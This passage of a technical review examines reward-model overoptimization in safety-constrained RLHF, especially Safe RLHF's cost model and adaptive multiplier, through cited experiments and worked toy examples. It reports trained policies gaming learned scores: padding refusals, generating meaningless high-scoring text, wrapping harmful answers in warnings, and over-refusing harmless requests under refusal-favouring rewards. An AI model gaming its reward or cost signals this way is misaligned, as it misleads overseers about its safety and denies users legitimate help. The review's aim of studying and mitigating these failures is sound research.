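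The PPO and best-of-n experiments used prompts from a third dataset, Unified-Feedback, to test the reward models on requests from a different distribution. The gold judge was a seven-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. The table shows how the gold score changed as optimization increased.

| Score used for optimization | Gold score in PPO | Gold score in best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
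| ODIN, which scores quality and length separately | Fell | Rose slightly |
| GRM, a preference model also trained to generate text | Rose | Fell |
| Separate preference and attribute models, combined | Rose steadily | Rose, but stayed below the preference model alone |
| Shared network, overall score only | Among the two best | Among the two best |
| Shared network, overall and attribute scores averaged | Among the two best | Among the two best |

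The separate pair did better in PPO than in best-of-n, possibly because best-of-n chooses among responses the starting policy already gives. The preference model probably ranks those fairly well, so a weaker attribute model mostly adds mistakes. PPO moves the policy further from its starting point, where a second score may correct some of the first one's mistakes.

The shared network's overall score, used alone, also outperformed the two separately trained models used together, so the extra labels helped even without a second model.

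ODIN's results suggest that removing one known bias may not prevent exploitation. Reward models often favor long answers, so ODIN learns a separate length score to keep length from inflating the quality score. Its gold score, which comes from the more trusted judge, still fell during PPO training. Splitting harm from helpfulness could likewise keep one from distorting the other but leave both scores open to exploitation through tone, formatting and other shortcuts.

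#### What the gold judge may have missed

Zhang and colleagues departed from the original protocol by training their reward models on the datasets' existing labels instead of labels from the gold model. Because the gold model was trained on different data, some of the gap between proxy and gold scores could come from different standards for scoring answers, even without exploitation.

A similar result did appear when the training data and prompts both came from Unified-Feedback. During PPO, the ordinary preference model's gold score rose slowly and then fell while its proxy score kept rising, but the shared network's gold score rose throughout.

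Even the ordinary preference model showed no clear hacking when the reward models were built on the larger Mistral-7B and the prompts again came from a different distribution. The stronger reward models may have reduced the hacking. But the gold judge was also built on a Mistral-7B model, so the judge and the reward models could have shared errors that the comparison couldn't reveal.

#### Why averaging attributes is different from subtracting harm

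The attributes in this experiment mostly rise and fall with overall quality, and Zhang and colleagues averaged them. Suppose two models score roughly the same quality, each with an error variance of 1, and their errors are unrelated. Their average has an error variance of 0.5, compared with the 2 calculated earlier for R − C. So the gain from adding an attribute model may come partly from averaging out errors, as in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. Subtracting a cost model's score wouldn't provide that benefit.

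Zhang and colleagues' theory has a similar limit. They prove that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c · overall score − ε

If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, an overall score of 6 guarantees an attribute average of at least 2. The proof assumes that the attributes rise with overall preference, but harmlessness often doesn't. It also only relates one learned score to another, so a response that exploits a flaw in the shared network to get a high overall score could get a high attribute average through the same flaw.

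### Stopping each score at its limit

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed the approach mentioned earlier, which uses multipliers to hold learned scores at limits set by a separate evaluation. They describe their work as the first study of overoptimization with combined reward models. They trained GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, to supply the next line of an everyday conversation. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the words matched a human reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

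They first trained policies to maximize each score alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the value of the learned score at that peak a *proxy point*, because beyond it the learned score is no longer a useful proxy.

The evaluation score was an average of other measures of word overlap and variety. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures to make overoptimization appear, not to represent human preferences. Their experiment can test a remedy, but it can't show how often real reward models need one.

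#### Limits that depend on each other

Moskovitz and colleagues then fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both learned scores. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the limits they had found by studying each score alone.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two scores, A and B, both reward wordiness, and true quality is

A + B − ½(A + B)²

Quality peaks at A = 1 if B stays at zero, and at B = 1 if A stays at zero. But raising both scores to 1 brings quality back to zero. The best combinations have A and B adding up to 1, so the safe limit for either score depends on the other.

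A reward and a cost could interact in the same way. A cost model might be reliable down to some score when the policy trains only for harmlessness, but fail at a higher score once the policy also trains for helpfulness.

#### Holding the scores in place

The method that did best by the end of training solves this problem:

minimize KL(policy ‖ starting policy) subject to E[A] = a and E[B] = b

The targets a and b are the proxy points, which are 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent in the main experiments. Each score has a multiplier between −1 and 1. Training raises a score that is below its target. If the score exceeds the target, the multiplier can turn negative, and training then lowers the score.

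Another version required the scores to reach at least their targets and did almost as well, although its intent score drifted past the limit. A third maximized both scores while keeping them below the limits. It did worse, probably because its multipliers swung back and forth during training.

The two successful versions also beat PPO with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues chose those weights after ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points, so the comparison was fair. When they trained for three times as long, the constrained policy was more stable than the fixed-weight one.

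The adaptive multiplier protected the policy only when the experimenters had set the right limits. With limits 10% higher, the same method pushed the scores past the point where they were useful, which hurt the evaluation score. With limits 10% lower, the policy improved quickly but leveled off too soon. Joint limits also worked better than limits found for each score separately.

Safe RLHF instead sets its limit on average cost according to how much harm developers will accept, as judged by the cost model, not how far they can trust that model. Dai and colleagues tightened the limit from 0 to −3 without a gold judge to check that lower cost scores still meant less harm. Safe RLHF also places no upper limit on reward, and its multiplier can't become negative to discourage suspiciously low costs.

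Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true evaluation. They made this more efficient by searching for good limits during a single, longer training run, which also gave strong results. The search still needed repeated evaluations, and they caution that it may have been easy because there were only two scores and a small range of achievable targets.

### The same constraint with a learned reward model

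*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested the best of these constrained methods on a more realistic task, training Alpaca-7B against proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. An eight-billion-parameter gold model labeled the 30,000 comparisons used to train each proxy. The test used only one learned reward, so it provides no evidence about limits that depend on each other.

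The constraint held the proxy score near its target, but the gold score kept changing. The researchers concluded that the proxy score alone may not be enough to identify where overoptimization begins. The method was also unstable, and its response lengths varied unpredictably.

The gold score can move this way because very different policies can have the same average proxy score and so satisfy the same constraint on that average. One policy might average 2 by giving answers that are truly worth 2, while another might give answers worth 0 that the proxy overrates by two points.

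The researchers also found that the proxy misjudged unfamiliar responses more often. They trained it to predict the text of its own training data, and counted a response as unfamiliar if it contained any token to which the proxy gave a very low probability. Over three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving familiar responses, but only 58% to 62% of those involving unfamiliar ones. Guessing would give 50%. Unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on, so the policy was moving towards responses that the proxy was bad at judging.

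Their own method assigns a low value to unfamiliar tokens during training. With all three proxies, its gold score kept rising and ended higher than that of any other method they tested. It needs only one reward model, and they leave extending it to several reward models, as in Safe RLHF, for future work.

Another experiment suggests that these patterns don't arise only from using a reward model as the gold judge. The researchers trained a new reward model on existing preference data and used GPT-4o instead of human raters to compare responses. After 79 steps of ordinary PPO, the policy won 50.8% of comparisons with the starting model. After 158 steps, it won only 46.8%, even though its score from the new reward model had kept rising.

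### Gold judges for both help and harm

A limited search for papers published since January 2025 found none that trained a policy on a helpfulness reward and a harm cost while using gold judges to track both helpfulness and harm. Several recent papers use separate scores but address other questions.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains a reward model and a cost model to evaluate its finished policies, and adds ratings from people who didn't know which model had written each response. Ratings of a finished policy can show that it is bad, but not whether quality fell while the learned scores were still improving. Comparisons that report safety rates from both a cost model and GPT-4 have the same limitation.

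*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims for a stronger guarantee that the trained model will meet its cost limit. But the limit applies to a learned cost, so a policy could meet it with high confidence and still give harmful answers that the cost model misses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* examines errors in Safe RLHF's cost model, but on fixed examples, so it can't show whether training makes those errors more common.

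Running the gold-judge protocol on Safe RLHF would also require separate plots for helpfulness and harm, each comparing a learned score with its own gold judge. A rise in the combined score R − λC could come from a change in λ rather than a better-scoring policy. KL divergence is a poor substitute for comparing training methods, because PPO in the original experiment moved much further from its starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement.

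## Does the policy exploit the cost model instead?

Safe RLHF adds a second learned score that the policy can exploit. This happens if training moves the policy towards responses that the cost model scores as less harmful than they are. If the problem grows with optimization, further training should also widen the gap between learned cost and actual harm. Researchers have found many mistakes in cost models, but they have done much less to test whether training moves the policy towards responses that exploit them, or whether the gap widens with further training.

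A policy can meet the cost limit and still give harmful responses if it offsets them with very safe ones or if the cost model misses them. It can also learn to refuse harmless requests if the cost model wrongly penalizes good answers to them.

### Offsetting harmful responses with very safe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the first of these problems *safety compensation*. In its example, a policy gives two responses with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe. With those costs, up to two thirds of a policy's responses could be unsafe before the average went over the limit.

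A policy can meet a limit on average cost while still giving harmful responses, even when the cost model scores every response accurately, because low costs offset high ones. This becomes exploitation if the policy can lower some costs artificially. Suppose the limit is 0 and two responses cost −5 and +8, for an average of +1.5. If reassuring wording lowers the first cost to −10 without making that response any safer, the average falls to −1 and the policy meets the limit, although the harmful response hasn't changed.

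Kim and colleagues' rescoring of Safe RLHF fits this pattern. Most of the inflation they found was in responses that already counted as safe, and this kind of inflation makes room for harmful responses.

To test whether compensation occurs in training, Peng and colleagues chose a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although the cost model classified nearly half its responses as unsafe. Safe RLHF did little to improve safety on these prompts. In its last training steps, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 still had costs above zero. These counts come from the cost model, so they show compensation but not that the cost model was wrong.

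#### Counting only positive costs

Their remedy, *rectified policy optimization* (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging:

maximize E[R] − β · KL − λ · E[max(C, 0)]

In the example with costs of −10 and +5, the average penalty is now +2.5 instead of −2.5. The weight λ rises, up to a limit, whenever a batch contains a response with a cost above zero, and it never falls. Responses with costs at or below zero train the policy only to be more helpful. With this change, only a few responses per batch still had costs above zero at the end of training.

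RePO removes the benefit of making safe responses look safer, but it depends more on the cost model correctly separating safe from harmful responses at zero. In the earlier example with three responses, the cost model missed a harm and gave the harmful answer a cost of −1, and the best policy chose that answer 58% of the time. Under RePO, all three responses would have a penalty of zero, and the policy would choose the harmful answer 67% of the time, however high λ rose. If the cost model wrongly scored a safe answer above zero, the penalty on that answer would keep growing as λ rose.

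Peng and colleagues' settings differ from Safe RLHF's in more than this one change, although they treat the comparison as a test of that change alone. When they trained Alpaca-7B with RePO, they multiplied the reward part of the loss by 0.1 and left the cost part at full strength. They then compared the result with the published Beaver-v1, which other researchers had trained. Some of RePO's advantage may therefore come from putting more weight on safety.

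*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes a method designed to give stronger assurance that the average cost is within the limit, but low-cost responses can still offset high-cost ones. The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also depends on a batch's average cost during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a 2026 method called RAD that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their mean.

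### Harm that the cost model misses

Peng and colleagues evaluated their policies with the cost model used in training and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10, and a score above 5 counted as safe. The table gives the share of responses each judge rated safe. The last column covers only prompts from the test set that the cost model also scored.

| Policy, starting from Alpaca-7B | Cost model | GPT-4o, all its prompts | GPT-4o, 100 shared prompts |
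|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.99% | 23.74% | 48% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | 81% |
| SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% | 69% |
| RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | 94% |

The first two columns seem to show severe exploitation. The cost model's safety rate was 20 points higher than GPT-4o's before training, 39 points higher after Safe RLHF, and 24 points higher after RePO.

But GPT-4o and the cost model mostly scored different prompts. GPT-4o's overall figures cover 518 prompts, of which only 100 came from the test set that the cost model scored. The other 418 came from four collections on physical safety, hateful speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. Peng and colleagues didn't use the cost model on these because they thought it might be inaccurate there. Some of the prompts, such as a request to justify holding soda in one's mouth for an hour to remove plaque, were hard in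 unusual ways. Safe RLHF's responses were safe on only 22% of the physical safety prompts.

On the shared test set, the cost model's safety rate started four points below GPT-4o's and ended almost ten points above it. This change of about 14 points is only slightly larger than the margin of error, which is roughly 12 points for 100 responses per policy.

Before Safe RLHF, the cost model rejected slightly more responses than GPT-4o did, so those figures don't show that it passed any responses GPT-4o rated unsafe. After training, however, GPT-4o rated 19% of the responses unsafe, while the cost model scored only about 9% above zero. If the 100 prompts are representative, the cost model must have passed at least half of the responses that GPT-4o rated unsafe.

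Constant error rates can't easily explain this. Suppose the cost model always missed the same share of harmful responses and wrongly flagged the same share of safe ones. As the policy became safer, the cost model would have fewer harmful responses to miss and more safe ones to flag, so its safety rate should have fallen relative to GPT-4o's. Instead it rose, which suggests that the harmful responses left after training were ones the cost model was worse at recognizing.

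That doesn't necessarily mean the policy learned to exploit the cost model. SACPO, which trains with DPO and never uses a cost model, had an even larger gap, about 12 points, on the same test set. But it did learn from the same group's harm labels, so both methods may have removed the kinds of harm that those labels identified well and left the kinds that the cost model also tended to miss.

The pattern also did not appear in a second model. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, the safety rate on the shared test set rose from 41.6% to 76.7% as measured by the cost model and from 37% to 73% as measured by GPT-4o, so the gap between the two measures hardly changed.

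#### Signs of exploitation in the responses

Peng and colleagues mention a more familiar kind of exploitation, in which policies generate meaningless text that may get better scores from the two models. They say that carefully scaling the reward and cost losses prevents this, but they don't report how often it happened or which score the text exploited.

One of their examples shows how padding might lower a response's cost score. When a user asked for a baseball player's home address, Safe RLHF's policy gave a one-sentence refusal. RePO's policy gave a long one that included advice to the user to protect their own personal information and a disclaimer that a machine-learning model had generated the response. These additions don't make the refusal safer, but without the learned scores we can't tell whether they lowered its cost.

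*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives a more worrying example from a Safe RLHF policy. Asked how to launder money through a business, the policy said that laundering was illegal and advised against it, then described ways to hide the money's origin. A cost model that put too much weight on the warning could have assigned this response too low a cost. Again, the paper doesn't report the response's learned cost, so the example doesn't show why training allowed the harmful answer.

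### False alarms in the cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticizes Safe RLHF mainly because its cost model rejects too many safe responses. The paper attributes this to the cost model's pairwise training and excessive sensitivity to alarming words.

#### Can a comparison push a safe response above zero?

In the paper's toy case, mentioned earlier, comparisons with a safer response push a safe response's cost just above zero. The safer response has a fixed cost of −0.9. Let C be the other response's cost and n the number of comparisons for each of its safety labels. The training loss is lowest when

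σ(C) = n · σ(−0.9 − C)

The left side is the safety label's downward pull, and the right side is the comparisons' upward push. The paper's result, C ≈ 0.1, assumes n = 2.

But *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives Safe RLHF's loss with two safety terms for every pair, so n = 1 and C = −0.45. More comparisons wouldn't push the response's cost above zero either, provided that every safer response had a negative cost. They could still leave it closer to zero, where a small error would matter more.

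A second example in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* has a more basic problem. It calculates the training loss with the two responses swapped, as if the safe one should have the higher cost. The safe response has a cost of about −0.92 and the unsafe one 2.61, so the ranking is correct, but the paper reports a large loss. With the responses in the correct order, the loss is only about 0.44.

#### Testing alarming words

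The paper's other evidence is how cost models scored actual responses on a scale from 0 to 1. One response tells a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored it 0.80, which the paper counts as unsafe, while the paper's own cost model scored it close to zero. Safe RLHF's model also gave 0.70 to a response that refused to help with social engineering and called the practice dangerous and unethical.

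These look like reactions to words such as "lockpick" and "dangerous", but other examples fit that explanation less well. An explanation of how forensic investigators detect poison scored 0.598, almost the same as a suggestion to read or play games while waiting at an airport (0.586). Advice on beating the competition at a bake sale scored 0.724. Testing a word's effect would require changing it without changing the response's meaning, which the paper didn't do.

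The paper also used XSTest, with a score that combines the shares of harmless and harmful prompts handled correctly:

score = 0.7 · (correct on harmless prompts / 250) + 0.3 · (correct on harmful prompts / 200)

Human judges and both cost models evaluated responses from two policies, one trained with Safe RLHF and the other with the paper's method.

| Judge | Score on Safe RLHF's responses | Score on the new policy's responses |
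|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| The paper's cost model | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Human verdict | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Safe RLHF's cost model often disagreed with human judgments of Safe RLHF's responses. Of the 250 responses to harmless prompts, the cost model counted 18 as correct, while people counted 221. It also accepted 14 refusals of harmful prompts, while people accepted 179. Taken at face value, these results mean that the cost model rejected nearly everything, including refusals.

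#### A conflict over the scale

Another test in the paper used 1,000 prompts from the paper's own collection, which included jailbreaks. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe. Human reviewers confirmed at least 714 as safe, and the cost model had wrongly flagged at least 628 of these as unsafe.

This result differs greatly from the 90.58% safety rate that Peng and colleagues found with one of Safe RLHF's cost models. Harder prompts could explain some of the difference, but the human verdicts show that they can't explain all of it.

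The problem may be how *Certifiable Safe RLHF* converted the scores. Safe RLHF's cost model puts the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero but has no fixed range, and Peng and colleagues report average costs from 7.51 down to −13.85. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports scores between 0 and 1 without explaining the conversion. If it used the sigmoid function, zero would become 0.5, which would then be the right cutoff. But if it scaled a range of −30 to 10 evenly to 0 to 1, zero would become 0.75, and a cutoff of 0.5 would reject every response with a cost above −10.

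A test on Safe RLHF's own data makes some error in the procedure more likely. On 1,000 test examples, the paper found that Safe RLHF's cost model recognized all 534 unsafe responses but only 44 of 466 safe ones, for an overall accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues had reported between about 85% and 96% for their cost models, and Peng and colleagues got 85.99% from a smaller one trained on data from Dai's group. A badly placed cutoff would make a model recognize every unsafe response and almost no safe ones.

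A bad cutoff can't explain everything, though. The human reviewers considered an answer about smuggling information unsafe, but it scored 0.839, lower than the 0.985 for a refusal to suggest a place for a murder. Ordinary rescaling would preserve that order. The cost model may have failed badly on these examples, or the researchers may have run it with the wrong input format.

Until someone resolves this, we can't use the 0.07 or the 94 responses to estimate how often Safe RLHF's cost model raises false alarms. The 90.58% isn't a reliable measure of actual safety either, because it comes from the kind of cost model used to train the policy.

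Even if the 94 is correct, it is poor evidence of exploitation. A policy that exploited its cost model should get good scores from it, but this one got bad scores for responses that people mostly considered safe.

The same test offers a small check on missed harm. Safe RLHF's cost model passed 94 responses, and human reviewers judged 8 of them (8.5%) unsafe. The paper's new cost model passed 786, and reviewers judged 72 of them (9.2%) unsafe. The new model passed many more safe responses, but the responses it passed weren't any more likely to be safe.

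#### Replacing the cost model

A more useful experiment in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* changed the cost model used in training but kept Safe RLHF's method for training the policy. It used the paper's curated prompts and JailbreakBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests. Human reviewers rated the responses, and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, also rated the JailbreakBench responses.

| Test and judge | Safe with the original cost model | Safe with the new cost model |
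|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts, human reviewers | 64.0% | 75.3% |
| JailbreakBench, human reviewers | 57.0% | 71.0% |
| JailbreakBench, WildGuard | 53.0% | 68.0% |

This is the clearest evidence that weaknesses in the cost model affect what the policy learns. If the researchers used the original scores correctly in training, this evidence doesn't depend on how the paper rescaled those scores for its other tests.

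This result doesn't show that keywords caused the weaknesses. The new cost model was better prepared for these tests because it started from a version of Llama 2 already trained to chat safely and learned from 2,500 examples chosen partly for their resemblance to jailbreak attacks. The original policy could also have done worse without exploiting any particular mistake, because its cost model gave it too little guidance about jailbreaks.

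### When false alarms reward refusal

If a cost model gives good answers a high cost and refusals a low one, a policy can improve its score by refusing harmless requests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening with a simpler reward, based on fixed rules rather than a learned cost model. The researchers trained models to answer questions about images, or refuse when the questions were risky.

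Under the first version of the reward, refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless request earned 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5. These payoffs favor the right decision in both cases, but a policy that can't tell which kind of request it has must weigh the risks. If p is the chance that the request is risky, refusal earns more when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p)

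This simplifies to p > 1/3. About 36% of the training prompts were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell which ones would do better by refusing everything than by answering everything. The reward also deducted 0.01 points per word, which further favored short refusals.

As training continued, the two-billion-parameter model's reward rose while the quality of its responses fell. A much larger model, used as the judge, rated the trained policy's responses almost one point worse on a ten-point scale than those from before reinforcement learning. It classified 42.6% of the trained policy's responses as reward hacking. That figure isn't a refusal rate, because Yao and colleagues had told the judge to count generic or irrelevant answers as well as needless refusals.

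A second version of the reward gave credit for matching words in a reference answer and removed the advantage of refusing ambiguous requests. The table shows the share of responses that the judge classified as reward hacking on clearly harmless or clearly risky prompts.

| Model size | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
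| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models exploited both rewards less often, but with the first reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's responses were still worse than its responses before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

Much of this over-refusal came from the balance between the rewards for answering and refusing, because the first reward correctly favored answers to clearly harmless requests. Ambiguous requests are closer to the cases where a cost model raises a false alarm. For those, the first reward gave a refusal 1.5 points more than an answer, whatever the image showed. When Yao and colleagues added such requests to training and testing, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. The new test prompts may also have been harder, so the incentive to refuse may not explain the whole increase.

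The experiment also shows how a crude check can introduce a new weakness. When Yao and colleagues rewarded responses for naming objects in the image, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. A response could earn this reward by listing objects without using them to answer the question. A policy could similarly exploit a cost model that relied on safety phrases.

Over-refusal can also arise without a cost model. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general training examples. Adding more safety data didn't consistently make the model safer, and its general abilities tended to decline. They call such models "over safe" because the models refuse harmless requests without understanding what makes a request dangerous. Frequent refusals alone therefore don't show that a policy has exploited its cost model.

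The published results for Safe RLHF don't suggest extreme over-refusal. In the XSTest evaluation from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, people judged that the Safe RLHF policy had handled 221 of the 250 harmless prompts correctly, so at most 11.6% were over-refusals. Kim and colleagues found that their version of Safe RLHF refused only 3.2% of the harmless prompts. If the cost model did reject most good answers, this had surprisingly little effect on the policy. One possible reason is that the cost model also gave refusals high costs, so refusing wouldn't have helped.

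### Does more training widen the gap?

Peng and colleagues measured safety rates by the cost model and by GPT-4o only before and after training, so their results can't settle this question. In those results, a lower learned cost didn't always mean a larger gap between the two rates. RePO reached a lower average cost than Safe RLHF (−13.85 versus −12.50), yet its two rates were closer together. Yao and colleagues did see reward and quality diverge during training, but they used a rule-based reward that favored refusal.

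Human ratings are the best evidence that Safe RLHF did more than train its policy to exploit the cost model's mistakes. Annotators found large reductions in harm in both Dai et al. and Kim et al., and GPT-4o's ratings also showed a large reduction on the 100 shared prompts. None of these judgments came from the cost model, so exploiting its mistakes can't explain the gains.

The policy became much safer overall, but it could still have exploited the cost model on some prompts. Retraining and choosing earlier versions could also have hidden further damage. The human results show that the full procedure greatly reduced harm on the tested prompts, but not how long a policy could train against one fixed cost model before learned cost and actual harm diverged.

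## Does the multiplier limit exploitation or pass it on?

In Safe RLHF, the multiplier λ changes only in response to the cost model's scores. If the policy exploits the reward model in a way that the cost model scores as harmful, λ rises and strengthens the penalty on harm. But if the policy exploits the cost model, measured cost falls and so does λ, which weakens the penalty when it is needed.

### The update step by step

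During training, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the two models score its responses. Dai and colleagues keep a moving average of the cost scores as their estimate of expected cost, and update λ using this rule:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α · (old λ) · (average cost − limit)

The step size α controls how fast λ moves. Updating ln λ instead of λ itself keeps λ above zero. The extra factor of λ, which comes from differentiating the penalty with respect to ln λ, makes λ rise faster than it falls. With α at 0.01 and λ starting at 1, λ doubles in 11 updates and again in five more if average cost stays five points over the limit. If average cost stays two points under the limit, λ halves in about 50 updates and again in about 100 more.

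The policy then trains on the sum of the reward loss and λ times the cost loss, divided by 1 + λ. At λ = 1 the two losses get equal weight, and at λ = 4 the cost loss gets 80%. The division prevents a large λ from producing huge steps.

Dai and colleagues reset λ at the start of each round. The last column shows how much the first update would raise λ if the average cost were five points over the limit.

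| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | α | First rise in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 11% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 22% |

They also plot λ and the moving average of cost during round one to show that λ shrinks once the policy meets the limit. But the plotted cost comes from the cost model, so the graph would look just as good if the policy had learned to exploit that model's errors.

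### When the cost model is wrong

In the earlier example with three responses, suppose again that the cost model wrongly gives the harmful answer a cost of −1 instead of +3. The table shows the best policy at several values of λ, with β = 1.

| λ | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Learned average cost | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 58% | −1.2 | +1.1 |
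| 2 | 42% | 16% | 42% | −1.4 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 94% | 2% | 5% | −1.9 | −1.7 |

If the limit is 0, the learned average cost is below it in every row. λ therefore falls from 1 towards zero, and the harmful answer rises from 58% to 67%.

A stricter limit of about −1.9 would raise λ to 5, but the policy would then refuse 94% of the time. No value of λ makes the safe answer more likely than the harmful one, because the cost model gives both a cost of −1. The harmful answer has a higher reward, so it stays about 2.7 times as likely as the safe one.

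A trusted judge could instead measure the average cost used to set λ, while the policy still trained on the faulty cost model. λ would have to rise to about 2.3 to bring the true average down to 0. The policy would then refuse 49% of the time, give the harmful answer 37% of the time and the safe answer only 14%. The judge's measurements would correct λ, but steering the policy towards the safe answer would require a better cost model.

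A fixed weight avoids the feedback but doesn't correct the cost model's original error. With an accurate cost model and a limit of 0, λ would settle at about 0.35. The next table compares a multiplier that keeps adapting with a weight that developers fix at 0.35. In the false-alarm case, the cost model gives the safe answer a cost of +3 instead of −1.

| Cost model | Weight on cost | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
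|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.35 either way | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| Missed harm | Fixed at 0.35 | 12% | 24% | 64% |
| Missed harm | Adapts to 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| False alarm | Fixed at 0.35 | 36% | 17% | 47% |
| False alarm | Adapts to 0.54 | 60% | 11% | 29% |

In the missed-harm case, the falling multiplier adds only three percentage points to the damage. Most of the damage comes from the wrong score, which also affects the fixed-weight policy. The multiplier matters more in the false-alarm case, where it raises refusals from 36% to 60%. The rise in λ isn't purely a mistake, because it also makes the harmful answer less common, but the policy now gives the safe answer only 11% of the time.

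Errors can also spread between topics, because every prompt shares the same λ. If the cost model misses harm in answers about privacy, the lower average cost reduces the penalty on answers about weapons too. If the policy finds wording that lowers half its cost scores by six points, the average falls by three, which would cancel out the tightening of the limit from 0 to −3 after round one.

### When the multiplier does help

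Now suppose the cost model is accurate but the reward model overrates the harmful answer by two points, giving it a reward of 4. At a fixed weight of 0.35, the policy would give that answer 77% of the time. An adaptive multiplier would rise to about 0.78 in response to the extra harm and hold the harmful answer to about 33%, close to its share before the error.

The multiplier λ has an advantage over a fixed weight because it can respond to reward model errors that nobody has noticed. It would respond the same way if a new batch of prompts drew out more harm than before. But it responds only to errors that raise measured cost. If the reward model overrates long or flattering answers that are otherwise harmless, the average cost doesn't change and λ doesn't correct the error.

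The multiplier can limit exploitation of the reward model if the cost model detects the resulting harm. It passes on exploitation of the cost model and can make it somewhat worse.

### Delay and oscillation

Even with perfect scores, λ can be wrong for much of training because it responds to past costs. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the usual update of λ to *integral control*, in which a controller adds up past errors. Suppose average cost is five points over the limit and then falls by one point per update. λ keeps rising until cost reaches the limit. It then pushes cost well below the limit before λ has fallen far enough to stop. Cost drifts back up, and the cycle can repeat.

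Stooke and colleagues saw these cycles when training simulated robots. They added two terms to the multiplier's update, one based on how far cost currently exceeds the limit and one based on how fast cost is changing. This damped the cycles and greatly reduced violations. The settings still need careful tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of training, warns that a multiplier that starts too low delays the search for safe behavior, and that too strong a response to current cost makes the multiplier oscillate.

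Small errors in λ can change the policy greatly when the KL penalty is weak. Li and colleagues give an example with two responses, in which the policy may choose the riskier one at most 30% of the time. The starting policy chooses it exactly 30% of the time, β is 0.05, and the correct λ is 1. From their numbers, the best policy would choose the riskier response 76% of the time at λ = 0.9 and only 5% of the time at λ = 1.1. In their simulation, ordinary updates never converged to the solution.

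An even simpler case shows why. Suppose one player adjusts x to raise the product xy while another adjusts y to lower it, and both move at once. The solution is x = y = 0, but each step moves them around it and slightly outwards. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 64% over 100 steps. The average of their positions can still be close to zero, which is why many guarantees cover only the average over training.

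It's unclear how much this affects Safe RLHF itself. Dai and colleagues plot λ and average cost only for the first round. In the next two rounds, they used a step size for λ four times as large, which could make overshooting more likely.

### Normalizing the combined score

Newer training methods create another way for λ to lose its intended effect. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for a separate network to estimate expected reward.

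Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show what happens when developers combine reward and cost first and normalize the total afterwards. Let σ_C be the standard deviation of the costs within the group and σ_S that of the combined score. Measured against costs that have already been put on a standard scale, the multiplier is effectively

effective λ = λ · σ_C / σ_S

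The weight on reward is rescaled in the same way, with the standard deviation of the rewards in place of σ_C. Because σ_S depends on λ, changing one multiplier changes the effective weight of every other term. If reward and cost are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, doubling λ from 1 to 2 raises the effective weight on cost only from 0.71 to 0.89, while the weight on reward falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

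Their solution is to normalize reward and cost separately before combining them. They tested both orders in three settings. In one, a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, and could break each rule at most 1% of the time. Combining reward and cost before normalizing pushed violations almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Normalizing first made training steadier and let the agent use its 1% allowance.

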